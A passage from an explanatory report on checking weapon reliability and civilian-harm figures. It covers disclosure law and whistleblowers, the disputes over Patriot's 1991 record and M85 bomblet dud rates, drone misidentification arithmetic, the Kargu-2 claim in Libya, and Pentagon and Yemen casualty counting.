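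Under a legal test from 1974, an agency that wanted to withhold a company's information usually had to show that disclosure would probably cause the company "substantial competitive harm". After a two-day trial, the district court found that the sales figures might help competitors, but not enough to meet that test, and ordered the department to release them. The department accepted the ruling, but a grocers' trade association appealed.

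The Supreme Court ruled for the grocers and abolished the test. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six justices, reasoned that "confidential" meant "private" or "secret" in 1966 and that judges should not add a requirement of harm. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

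Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, partly dissented. He agreed that "substantial competitive harm" was too strict a test, but wanted companies to show genuine harm to their business, not just embarrassment. The difference matters for drones because a poor crash rate can be embarrassing without containing anything a rival could copy. But it could also reduce the maker's sales, and Breyer counted lost customers as real harm, so even his test might have protected the crash rate.

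The ruling changed less for information that companies volunteer, which the federal appeals court in Washington had protected since 1992 if the company didn't customarily publish it. The ruling mainly affects data that companies must submit, which would be the most useful kind for comparing drones.

A 2016 amendment to the Act restores some requirement of harm. An agency may now withhold a record under most exemptions, including this one, only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. The justices didn't apply the amendment because the newspaper had made its request years earlier. Lower courts have disagreed about how far a company's loss of secrecy counts as harm by itself.

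The Pentagon could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in the rules of the next Gauntlet that it will publish each model's launches, arrivals and hits. According to the Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute*, a company can't treat information as confidential if the agency told it beforehand that it would publish it. If the Pentagon says nothing, a long history of protecting similar data can amount to an implied promise to keep doing so.

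Who records the results also matters, because when soldiers run a test and record the hits themselves, the count is normally the government's own information and not something it obtained from the company. The Justice Department reasons similarly that a supplier has a weak claim that its price is confidential, since what the government pays reflects the government's own actions.

### Employees who report a danger

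A contractor's engineers know about test logs that outsiders may not know to request. Federal law forbids a defence contractor to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. CustomsMobile's *Contractor employees*, which reproduces the statute, lists gross mismanagement of a defence contract, gross waste, abuse of authority, breaches of law connected with a contract (including the competition to win it), and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. To be protected, employees need only a reasonable belief that they have evidence of one of these.

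To be protected, a contractor's employees must also tell the right person. An older version of the law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2409*, lists members and committees of Congress, inspectors general, GAO, the Pentagon officials who oversee the contract and the Justice Department. Congress later added courts and company managers whose job includes investigating misconduct. Journalists are not on the list, so an engineer who gives a newspaper a test log can't rely on this law. The law also doesn't give anyone the right to disclose classified information to someone without clearance.

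A drone can also perform badly without anyone breaking the law. An engineer who knows that it misses six times in ten has evidence of a poor weapon, but not necessarily of a danger to the public. If the company told the Navy that the drone misses only once in ten, the engineer may have evidence of fraud. If the buyer is a foreign government and there is no American contract, much of the list doesn't apply.

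The protection mostly helps employees after they have been dismissed. A dismissed employee can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, and if the complaint succeeds, the department can order the company to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages. The employee may go without a salary for many months while the case is decided, and the company still has the test logs. The former manager who complained about the V-BAT went to the Labor Department, which handles cases under separate whistleblower laws.

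### What secrecy protects

The best argument for secrecy is that failure data can help an enemy. If a log shows that a drone loses its way when jammed on a particular frequency, an enemy who reads it learns which frequency to jam. Auditors with security clearances, such as the testing office, can read such a log and publish only their conclusions. The Pentagon can also publish the total number of failures without their causes or conditions, or delay publication until engineers have fixed the fault.

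The length of the period that a total covers makes a large difference. Suppose a force launches 200 drones a month and 140 hit. The enemy tries out a new jammer for one month, and hits fall to 100. Monthly figures would show a drop from 70% to 50%, which would tell the enemy that the jammer works. A figure for the whole year would be

(11 × 140 + 100) ÷ 2,400 = 68%

and the drop would be almost invisible. The enemy can also count many of the drones that fall on its own side of the front, so a yearly total may reveal more to taxpayers than to enemy engineers.

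The objection to publication still holds in some cases. If only one unit uses a drone, at one front, even a yearly hit rate helps the enemy work out how many drones to expect for each target. Delaying publication doesn't help much when a fault has no fix, or when the maker has put the same software into its next aircraft. A fault also remains useful to an enemy until the last foreign customer has installed the repair. In these cases the full record should go to auditors. The drawback is that the public has to trust their verdict, because outsiders can't check it without the figures.

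Companies' worry about copying is strongest for raw logs, from which a competitor could learn how the flight controls respond to a gust or when the software stops pursuing a target. The worry is weak for counts of crashes and flight hours, which contain no design information. Auditors can sign nondisclosure agreements, as support contractors already do.

Companies might also record less if they expect publication. In the grocery case, the Supreme Court made the related point that assurances of privacy can encourage companies to cooperate with the government and supply information it needs. A buyer can make complete records a condition of purchase, but that covers only flights under the contract. In a company's private experiments, an engineer who fears bad publicity may not write down what went wrong. Early development flights deserve the same confidentiality as the military's safety investigations.

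Makers are also right that raw crash counts mislead, as the V-BAT's fifty crashes do without the matching flight hours, but this is mostly a reason to publish the flights and hours too. Some readers would still quote only the number of crashes, and a careful company would sometimes lose a sale to a luckier one. For a new drone with 12 flights, even a complete record is weak evidence of reliability, so it is reasonable to wait for a larger sample before publishing a rate. The Pentagon could set the minimum sample size before testing starts, so that a maker can't decide after poor results that its sample is too small.

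## Patriot in 1991 and the M85 bomblet in 2006: how outsiders checked two earlier weapons

Outsiders can sometimes check a weapon's reliability figure using evidence from its use in war, even when the maker and the army hold all the records. In the 1990s, physicists used television footage to dispute the US Army's claims for the Patriot missile in the Gulf War. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, a Norwegian-led team counted unexploded bomblets in olive groves. Both official figures were far too favourable. The bomblet count also gave a fairly good replacement estimate, but nobody outside knows Patriot's true success rate.

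### Patriot's falling success rate

Patriot is an American air-defence missile that explodes near its target and sprays it with metal fragments. In 1991 crews in Israel and Saudi Arabia fired it at Iraqi Scud missiles, the first combat use of any defence against ballistic missiles. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999) reports that Patriot "engaged" about 44 Scuds, meaning that crews launched at least one Patriot at each, whatever happened next. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues wrote the paper after serving on a panel that the American Physical Society appointed to examine the dispute over Patriot's performance.

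During the 1991 Gulf War, officials put the Patriot missile's success rate at 100%, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*. The Army then lowered that figure several times. In September 1992, *Operation Desert Storm*, a report by the congressional audit office (GAO, then the General Accounting Office), found strong evidence of success in only about 9% of engagements.

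| Who and when | Rate | Scuds, out of about 44 | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, March 1991 | 96% | 45 of 47, by the count at the time | Interception |
| Army, February 1992 | About 70% | About 31 | Warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted from the protected area |
| Army, April 1992 | 59% | About 26 | Much the same, after a new assessment |
| Army, April 1992 | 52% | About 23 | Warhead destroyed |
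| Army, April 1992 | 25% | About 11 | Warhead destroyed, with high confidence |
| GAO, September 1992 | 9% | About 4 | Warhead destroyed, with strong evidence |

The standards of success and proof get stricter with each of the last three rows, so those figures don't contradict the 59%. But the Army was correcting itself when it lowered its figure from 96% to 59%.

The Army had little data for counting Patriot's successes. Crews didn't routinely run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared that the recorders would cause malfunctions. In *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony to Congress on behalf of the auditors, Davis (1992) described two sources the Army used instead. One was a spreadsheet that an officer had compiled from telephone calls, in which operators several times reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The other was a draft report by a single engineer,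 who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and often reached the craters after someone had filled them in. The engineer assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless there was damage on the ground, but some units had never looked for damage. One photograph of a "disabled warhead" actually showed a fuel tank.

Patriot's computer also misled its crews by recording a probable kill when a missile exploded at the target's predicted position, even if the explosion was up to six times too far away to be effective. Some Scuds broke up in flight and landed as duds without being fired at. If, for example, one warhead in five would have been a dud anyway, the Army's method could have given Patriot a 20% success rate even if every missile had missed.

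By April 1992 the Army had paid Patriot's maker, Raytheon, $520,000 for helping with the assessment. The Army had good reason to consult Raytheon's engineers, who knew the missile better than anyone, but they were helping to assess their own product.

### How the auditors graded the kills

The auditors concentrated on the roughly 11 engagements in which the Army had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead, and sorted them by kind of evidence. About four had strong support, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or a radar track on which the Scud suddenly slowed and debris appeared. For the other seven, the Army had computer data showing that a Patriot had come close to the Scud, and reports of no damage on the ground. The auditors didn't accept this as proof. A Patriot official told them that "high confidence" meant only that the evidence was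 better than for the other engagements.

The 9% is the share of engagements with a well-documented success, though people often quote it as Patriot's success rate. Patriot may also have destroyed the warheads of some of the other 40 Scuds without leaving good evidence. According to the report's subtitle, the data to settle the question do not exist.

Others who saw official data were harsher. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold*, Hildreth (1992), of the Congressional Research Service, reviewed the Army's assessment and told the committee that the Army's 1991 data would support only one warhead kill. According to The Independent, Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, said there was no evidence of more than one successful interception.

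### What the news cameras recorded

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had no access to the Army's records, so he used footage that television crews had shot, often from their hotels. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, Lewis and Postol (1993) analysed 33 attempts to intercept a total of 18 Scuds.

Their method treats the fireball of an exploding Patriot as a fixed point in the sky, because air friction stops it almost at once. The Scud, falling at about 2 km per second, moves roughly 70 metres between video frames. An analyst can therefore measure on the screen how far the Scud is from the fireball when the fireball first appears, and divide that by how far the Scud moves in one frame.

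On 26 January 1991 a battery in Riyadh fired two Patriots at one Scud. When the first exploded, the Scud appeared nine frame-lengths away. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who disputed the method at a congressional hearing, objected that a Scud flies on after the explosion and before the camera takes its next picture, so even a perfect hit looks like a late one. He was right about this effect, but it can account for at most one frame-length. If the Patriot exploded on the Scud's path, the miss was therefore at least

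(9 − 1) × 70 = 560 metres

and a Patriot had to explode within a few metres to be likely to destroy the warhead. Filming at an angle makes both distances look shorter by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If the explosion was far to one side of the path, it was a miss anyway.

The second Patriot's fireball covered the Scud on the screen, so this measurement couldn't show whether the Patriot hit it. The warhead came out of the fireball and exploded on the ground about 11 seconds later. Postol (1992) told Congress that the Patriot had apparently homed in on a piece of the Scud's fuel tank. Across all the footage, Lewis and Postol found two attempts in which Patriot had probably damaged a Scud, but no clear evidence that it had destroyed any warhead.

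GAO's auditors rejected the videos as well, concluding in *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) that nobody could rely on them to count hits and misses. The images were poor and had no depth, the videos ran at 30 frames per second while test-range cameras recorded 120 to 250, and broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together. But the auditors relied on experts, including some from industry and the Army, and did no technical review of their own. They also asked whether the videos could prove conclusively that Patriot hit no Scuds, which is much harder to establish than that it usually missed.

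Sullivan and colleagues examined the technical objections in detail and found them "largely wanting". Lewis and Postol had used uncut tapes when they could, which partly answers the worry about splicing. A better objection is that their criteria made it hard for a Patriot intercept to count as a success, since a clean kill might look much like an ordinary Patriot explosion. Lewis and Postol did describe a kill as a cloud of debris that should stop in the air, with no explosion on the ground afterwards, but video is still better at identifying large misses than at confirming kills.

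The footage shows at least part of slightly more than half of the engagements, but Lewis and Postol analysed only 18 of the roughly 44 in detail. Still, if Patriot destroyed none of those 18 warheads, the Army's 23 kills must all have come from the other 26 engagements, a success rate of 88%. There is no obvious reason why Patriot should have done so much better in those.

### Why Patriot struggled, and what the dispute changed

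Iraq had modified its Scuds to fly farther, and they came down at about 2.0 to 2.2 km per second, faster than the 1.6 to 1.8 km per second of the Soviet missiles that engineers had prepared Patriot for. The modified Scuds also tended to break up on the way down, and some spiralled. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, at least 45% of the Patriots launched went after debris or false targets. The Army had little time to prepare. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army owned three of the improved Patriots, and it adapted the software to the faster Scuds in less than a week.

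The worst failure occurred at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, where a battery had run continuously for more than 100 hours. Patriot's designers had expected a battery to stay in one place for only a few hours, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992). A calculation error grew the longer the system ran, so the radar looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong part of the sky. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. Army officials had learned of a loss of accuracy from Israeli data two weeks earlier, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). This failure doesn't lower any of the success rates in the table, because the crew never launched a Patriot and so never "engaged" the Scud.

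The dispute made the Army lower its claims, but after the 2003 invasion of Iraq it again claimed a perfect record. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) reports that Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information called this "at best, a wild twisting of the facts". She pointed to the Army's own report, which listed 23 Iraqi launches and nine interceptions. Those numbers don't give a success rate either, because Patriot had no reason to fire at all 23 missiles, one of which blew itself up shortly after launch.

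### A bomblet that should fail once in a hundred times

The evidence about the M85 is easier to interpret, because bomblets that fail to explode stay on the ground. The M85 is an Israeli bomblet that weighs about 300 grams. An artillery shell carries 49 of them and releases them in the air, and each should explode on landing. If one doesn't, a self-destruct device should set it off a few seconds later. Those that still don't explode are duds, which can kill people long after the war.

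Armies and manufacturers said that fewer than 1% of M85 bomblets became duds. British forces fired more than 100,000 of them in Iraq in 2003, and their commanders assumed a dud rate of 0.74%. Norway tested 9,408 bomblets from its own stock in 2006, an unusually large sample for a weapon test, and found 104 duds, or 1.11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 1.3%.

In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared these figures with how the bomblets had performed in southern Lebanon, where Israel used them in 2006. King was a bomb-disposal specialist, Dullum a scientist at Norway's defence research establishment and Østern an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines.

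To calculate a failure rate, the team needed the number of bomblets fired. Israel had not released that number, so the team estimated it by counting shells. A shell that has released its bomblets leaves an empty casing, a crater where the casing landed, and a base section that drops off separately. The team used these remains to work out how many shells had opened over a site, and multiplied by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. Clearance workers then searched the surface and the top 20 cm of soil for duds. The team also counted duds that others had already removed, if it could establish where they had been.

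The evidence at three sites was good enough for a firm figure. The team found at least 19 duds from at most four shells at the first, 17 from three at the second and 6 from one at the third. That makes 42 duds among 392 bomblets, or 10.7%. There would have been about four duds at the Norwegian rate.

At other sites the researchers couldn't count the shells, so they worked backwards from the number of duds. At one site, about 20 duds lay in an area of 50 by 50 metres. If only 1% of bomblets had failed, some 40 shells would have had to hit that area, and the ground showed no sign of so many strikes.

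### Could the 10% be wrong?

The obvious weakness is the choice of sites. People reported places where they had found duds, so a strike that left none would never have entered the sample. The size of this bias can be estimated. If 1% of bomblets fail, the chance that a shell leaves no duds is

0.99⁴⁹ = 0.61

so 61% of strikes by a single shell would go unreported. The other 39% would leave 1.26 duds on average, and a team that studied only those would calculate a failure rate of about 2.6%. This bias can therefore more than double a 1% rate, but it can't turn 1% into 10%. It would be worse if the team had gone to the most heavily contaminated places first, but the local mine-action centre assigned sites by their location, not by the number of duds.

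Two further errors would make the rate too high. A shell that left no trace would be missing from the denominator, and a dud from a shell that had failed to open properly might be counted. The researchers tried to exclude such duds, and at the third site they left out 43 from three shells that had opened too low or not at all. Including them would have raised the failure rate there from 12% to 25%. The 12% rate is a fairer measure of the bomblet itself, but 25% is more relevant to a farmer.

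Another clearance organisation, the Mines Advisory Group, estimated a dud rate of only 1.5% to 3% at a different site, but it based this on a quick visit and expected a full search to find more duds. Norwegian People's Aid also had a stake in the result, since it opposed exempting such bomblets from a ban, and Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study. But the team published its maps, counts and exclusions, so a critic could redo the calculations.

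Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a failure. The M85's maker cited a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which included only duds whose fuses had armed. Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers to imitate rough handling, and 18 of them exploded.

### Why the test range gave a better result

The Norwegians fired more than 9,000 bomblets at flat, hard gravel, on which the impact fuse works well. The self-destruct device, which was supposed to make the M85 safe, was therefore tested in only 35 of them, and it failed in nine.

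Soft soil can't explain the Lebanese result, though, because the ground there was mostly hard too. A better clue is how many of the duds were armed. In Norway, unarmed duds made up about 1% of all bomblets and armed ones about 0.1%. In Lebanon the duds were split roughly evenly, so each kind made up around 5% of all bomblets. Unarmed duds were therefore about five times as common in Lebanon as in Norway, and armed ones about fifty times.

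A more powerful propellant charge may explain some of the unarmed duds, because it makes the shell spin faster, which can damage bomblets as they leave the shell. In the Norwegian test, the failure rate was 0.92% with the weaker of two charges and 1.47% with the stronger, and Israel had guns that could fire an even stronger charge. Faster spin explains the armed duds less well, because their impact fuse and self-destruct device had both failed. The two share a detonator, so a bad detonator disables both. King and colleagues suspected faulty explosive parts in such cases. They doubted that age had made much difference, but the bomblets in Lebanon were six or seven years older than those in the Norwegian test, and explosive parts do deteriorate.

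### From a failure rate to a ban

The study came out while more than 90 countries were negotiating a ban on cluster munitions. Some wanted to exempt bomblets with a self-destruct device, or those with a failure rate below 1%. King and colleagues argued that no one could verify such a limit, because the M85 had nearly met it in tests and then failed about ten times as often in war.

Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008. It sets no permitted failure rate, and a self-destruct device alone doesn't exempt a weapon. Britain, which had proposed exempting bomblets with such devices, joined the ban and gave up its M85s. Israel and the United States did not join. It is hard to tell how much the study contributed, because campaigners and several governments were already pressing for a broad ban.

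The convention exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than 4 kg, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself. Negotiators thus replaced a failure rate, which they couldn't check, with design features that an inspector can verify. But the exemption doesn't limit how often such a weapon may pick the wrong target.

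### What carries over to drones

Investigators could use the method from Lebanon to find out how often a drone's warhead fails. They would search an area for wreckage and compare the number of unexploded drones with the number that exploded. This would give a failure rate only for drones that reached the area, because those that crashed on the way would lie elsewhere and no shell casing would show how many were launched.

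The method doesn't work for misidentification. An unexploded bomblet is clearly a failure, but a burnt-out tractor looks the same whether the software mistook it for an armoured vehicle, a pilot chose it, or the drone hit it after missing another target. Investigators can learn more if the drone's computer survives, as one did at Zaporizhzhia, but a strike drone that works properly usually destroys its computer. Street cameras can help establish where a drone flew and what it hit, without the bias of footage selected by drone crews, but they can't show what the software recognised.

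A drone's log may not show the error either, because it records only the computer's assessment, as with Patriot's "probable kills". If a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank and hits it, the log will record that it recognised and hit a tank. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the log with the camera image or with what was on the ground.

The auditors' way of grading evidence would also work well for drone strikes. Investigators could put a wrong strike in the top grade if they had the log and the image, and in a lower one if they had only wreckage and witnesses. They would have to report the ungraded strikes too. A few well-documented errors would not mean that errors are rare, just as four well-documented kills did not mean that Patriot had destroyed only four warheads.

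## Civilian deaths: which errors governments investigate and record

An armed force notices when one of its drones crashes, but it may never learn that a drone killed the wrong person unless a witness, a journalist or one of its own analysts reports it. The United States investigates many such reports and publishes how many civilians its forces killed, but it seldom explains why, so outsiders can't tell how many died because a person or a computer mistook them for a target. Critics often take such gaps as proof that governments are indifferent to civilian deaths, a charge that in the American case fits the political leadership much better than the senior officers.

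### A 90% hit rate with a third of the targets wrong

Suppose 1,000 objects come into a drone's view and 100 of them are lawful targets. The software detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else:

0.95 × 100 = 95 correct flags

0.05 × 900 = 45 wrong flags

The software flags 140 objects, but 45 of them (32%) are not targets. Its maker could still truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, because it classifies 950 of 1,000 objects correctly.

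If drones then attack all 140 objects and hit 90% of them, they hit 126, including about 40 that are not targets. The unit reports a 90% hit rate and no crashes. Neither number would change if engineers removed every wrong flag.

As with the tanks and tractors in a Ukrainian village, the share of wrong flags rises as lawful targets become rarer:

| Lawful targets per 1,000 objects | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
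|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

A test range with as many tanks as tractors matches the first row, and a road behind the front may be closer to the third. For only 1% of flags to be wrong in the middle row, the software could flag no more than about one in 940 non-targets. To support that rate at 95% confidence, testers would have to show it roughly 2,800 varied non-targets without a single false alarm. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum false-alarm rate.

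An operator who must approve each attack can remove many of the errors. If the operator rejects 36 of the 45 wrong flags and mistakenly rejects five of the 95 correct ones, 99 attacks remain, of which nine (9%) are wrong. If the operator has three seconds per decision and approves everything, 32% of the attacks are wrong.

### The records behind a misidentification rate

To calculate how often a drone and its crew attack the wrong thing, investigators need a list of every engagement, including those that the operator called off. Without the cancelled attacks, the record hides the software errors that people caught. For each engagement they also need to know what the software reported, what the operator saw and did, and who or what was really there. Together, these records can separate causes that look identical from the outside:

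| Software's report | Operator's decision | What was there | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Approved the attack | A tractor | The software misidentified it and the operator didn't notice |
| Tractor | Attacked anyway | A tractor | Operator's mistake, or a deliberate attack |
| Tank | Approved the attack | A tank, but the drone hit a house | A miss |
| Tank | Approved the attack | A tank with civilians beside it | No misidentification; someone overlooked or accepted the danger |
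| None; the weapon flew to fixed coordinates | Approved the attack | A school, listed as a military building | Outdated intelligence |

Only the first row counts against the recognition software. The fourth may not legally be an error, so the number of civilians killed doesn't measure the number of mistakes. The law of war permits attacks that will foreseeably kill some civilians if their deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage.

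Evidence about civilian deaths is the hardest to collect, because investigators have to find out who died, often in enemy territory. If they establish the facts for only 60 of 100 attacks and find three errors, the true error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 43%, depending on how many of the other 40 attacks were errors.

The last row resembles what investigators reportedly found in Minab, Iran, where an American missile hit a primary school on the first day of the war in February 2026. The strike killed up to 168 people according to *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (Finley, 2026), and 175 or more according to Senator Jack Reed in *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*. Early reports on the military's inquiry attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection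 program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry in late August. If the missile flew to the coordinates it was given, a table of hit rates would count the strike as a success.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous drone hunted people rests on two sentences in a UN report on Libya. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government began an offensive, with Turkish help, against troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish strike drone with rotors. In the next sentence, the panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack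 targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operator.

The first sentence uses "or", so it does not specify which kind of drone attacked whom. The second describes the weapons' programming, not an attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target. The panel gave no date, place or victim for such an attack. Its list of embargo violations does record the Kargu-2 as a Turkish delivery, identified on 27 May 2020, so the drone's presence in Libya is much better documented than its use there.

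The deaths are just as uncertain. In the panel's next paragraph, "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, not to people. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. A press commentary in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study from the International Committee of the Red Cross, also discusses what the UN text does not say.

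The drone's maker, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM has a commercial interest in the answer, which could favor either claiming autonomy or denying it, since autonomy attracts both buyers and calls for a ban. Neither STM's denial nor a photograph of the wreckage would settle the question. Investigators would need the drone's memory, its settings on the day or a credible account from its crew.

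Even proof that a drone had selected and attacked the retreating soldiers autonomously would not have shown an error, because such soldiers are normally lawful targets and the drone may have worked as its owners intended.

### Short-range drones in Ukraine

UN monitors have far better evidence about deaths in Ukraine, where they can interview survivors and check medical records. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine reported in *Deadly Drones* (2025) that short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured at least 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. These figures include only cases the mission could verify. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published how many attacks the drones made.

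The monitors can sometimes find evidence of intent in how an attack unfolds. A single strike on a cyclist could be a mistake by a pilot with a blurred picture, but it is much harder to explain as a mistake if the drone follows the cyclist around two corners or a second drone attacks the ambulance. Another UN body, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to crimes against humanity. It relied on such patterns and on strike videos posted on Russian social media channels.

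Pilot error and machine error are harder to tell apart. The monitors know who died, where, and usually what kind of weapon exploded, but not what the pilot saw on screen, when the radio link failed, or whether software was steering for the last few hundred metres. People flew most short-range drones throughout the period of the UN count, so human decisions or mistakes probably caused most of the deaths. That inference gets weaker as more drones carry software that steers the final approach, known as terminal guidance.

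Wreckage could help show whether a pilot was guiding the drone when it struck. An optical fibre suggests that a pilot had video until impact, whereas a drone with a powerful onboard computer and no antenna, like the one at Zaporizhzhia, must have flown its last stretch without a pilot. If monitors recorded these parts for every drone they examined, they could at least report how many civilians died in attacks by drones that were able to choose a target, though not how many of those choices were errors.

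### The Pentagon's programme, from 2022 to 2026

The American armed forces began building a system that could have produced many of the missing records. In August 2022, after years of heavy civilian casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon published an action plan with 133 steps, which were supposed to be complete by September 2025. One of its 11 objectives was to reduce target misidentification, partly through "red teams", independent staff who look for reasons a planned target might be the wrong one. The plan also included a shared database in which every command would record civilian harm in the same format.

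Both parties helped create the policy. Hunke, who works on American policy at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, traces it to a mandate from Congress and to work that began under the first Trump administration. The Pentagon finished its instruction on civilian harm in December 2023. Congress also wrote into law the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff and collects lessons from past strikes. The centre must report on its work, and the Department of War's *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations* is its public account of the year to September 2024.

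The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that most of the programme's 11 objectives were mostly complete by February 2025 and that the database was on track to open that October. But the programme was badly run. Its steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which steps, and an official called the data in its progress tracker incomplete and inaccurate. In 2024, Congress's auditors recommended that the Pentagon set goals for measuring the plan's effect, but it refused. Nobody can therefore say how many lives the programme saved, which made it easier to criticise.

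In early 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing the programme. According to ProPublica, nine chose the smallest cut, and the other two rejected all three options. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth cut the programme far more deeply than the commanders wanted:

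| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 people | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center | 40 | 9 |

The figures for the centre come from *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), and the others from ProPublica. Central Command had said it needed at least nine people to function. The Army also stopped paying for the database, so it never opened. Turse reports that the Pentagon instead developed an AI assistant to speed up the assessments. Such a tool may help one remaining analyst sort through reports, but it can't interview witnesses and may make mistakes that a larger staff would have caught.

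Officials gave several reasons. The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant. That has some basis, since targeting staff and military lawyers already had to protect civilians, but the Joint Staff, which advises on operations, disagreed. Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the work "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality", and he later promised to end "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement".

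The Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the legal requirement for the centre, but the inspector general noted a year later that the requirement still applied. The inspector general also warned that the Pentagon might not be complying with its own policy. An analysis in Just Security, a journal on law and national security, said the cuts violated both that policy and federal law. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, replied that the centre still had full-time staff and that the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. He expected to finish reviewing the policy by the end of 2026.

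By then Colby had begun to back down. In April 2026 he proposed to rebuild the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its old size. It would have stayed at that size if Hegseth had accepted the nine commanders' choice a year earlier. In August ProPublica still reported that the programme could soon be revived.

### Counting the dead in Yemen

The United States bombed the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, from 15 March to 6 May 2025 in Operation Rough Rider. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, made public in August 2026, attributes 153 civilian deaths to the campaign. Three other groups counted more. The Yemeni organisation Mwatana for Human Rights published its count in *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026). The Guardian reported a count by the monitoring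 group Airwars in June 2025, and *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year* (DeCamp, 2026) cites one by the Yemen Data Project.

| Who counted | Killed | Injured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 153 | 243 | Department of War |
| Mwatana | 208 | 341 | Mwatana for Human Rights |
| Airwars | 224 | Not given | The Guardian |
| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 | 467 | DeCamp |

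The Pentagon's count of 153 deaths is between 64% and 74% of the independent counts. The main reason may be that it had not finished counting. The 153 deaths come from three strikes, on Sanaa, on the fuel port of Ras Isa and near Saada. In February 2026 the Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents that outside organisations had reported. If those incidents killed an average of four to six civilians each, adding them would bring the official count level with the independent ones.

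Mwatana and the Pentagon also used different methods. Mwatana's staff visited several of the sites and interviewed 59 people with first-hand knowledge, including survivors, relatives and witnesses. The Pentagon used intelligence, imagery and public sources, and said its staff could not safely visit contested territory. It counts a death if an American operation "more likely than not" caused it. It correctly points out that outside groups lack its intelligence and its records of planned strikes, which can matter when the dead may include fighters. But analysts working from satellite images are also likely to miss people whom neighbours could identify.

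The official report also contradicts itself. Its table gives 68 killed and 47 injured near Saada, while the text below gives 47 killed and 68 injured. The total of 153 deaths uses the table's figure. If the text is right, the total is 132 killed and 264 injured. A mistake this large in a list of three strikes suggests that nobody checked it very carefully.

Civilian casualty counts also depend on who is classed as a civilian. The same report finds no civilian casualties from the strikes that American forces began in 2025 against people it calls "narco-terrorists" in the Western Hemisphere, and refers readers to its definitions of civilians and combatants. If an attacker mistakes a civilian for a combatant and never corrects the label, the count can leave that person out.

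None of the four counts gives a rate of error. The official table lists each Yemen strike only as "Air", without the weapon or the cause. Readers can't tell whether a drone took part, whether anyone misidentified a target, or whether commanders knew that civilians were at the port and attacked anyway.

### Testing the charge of indifference

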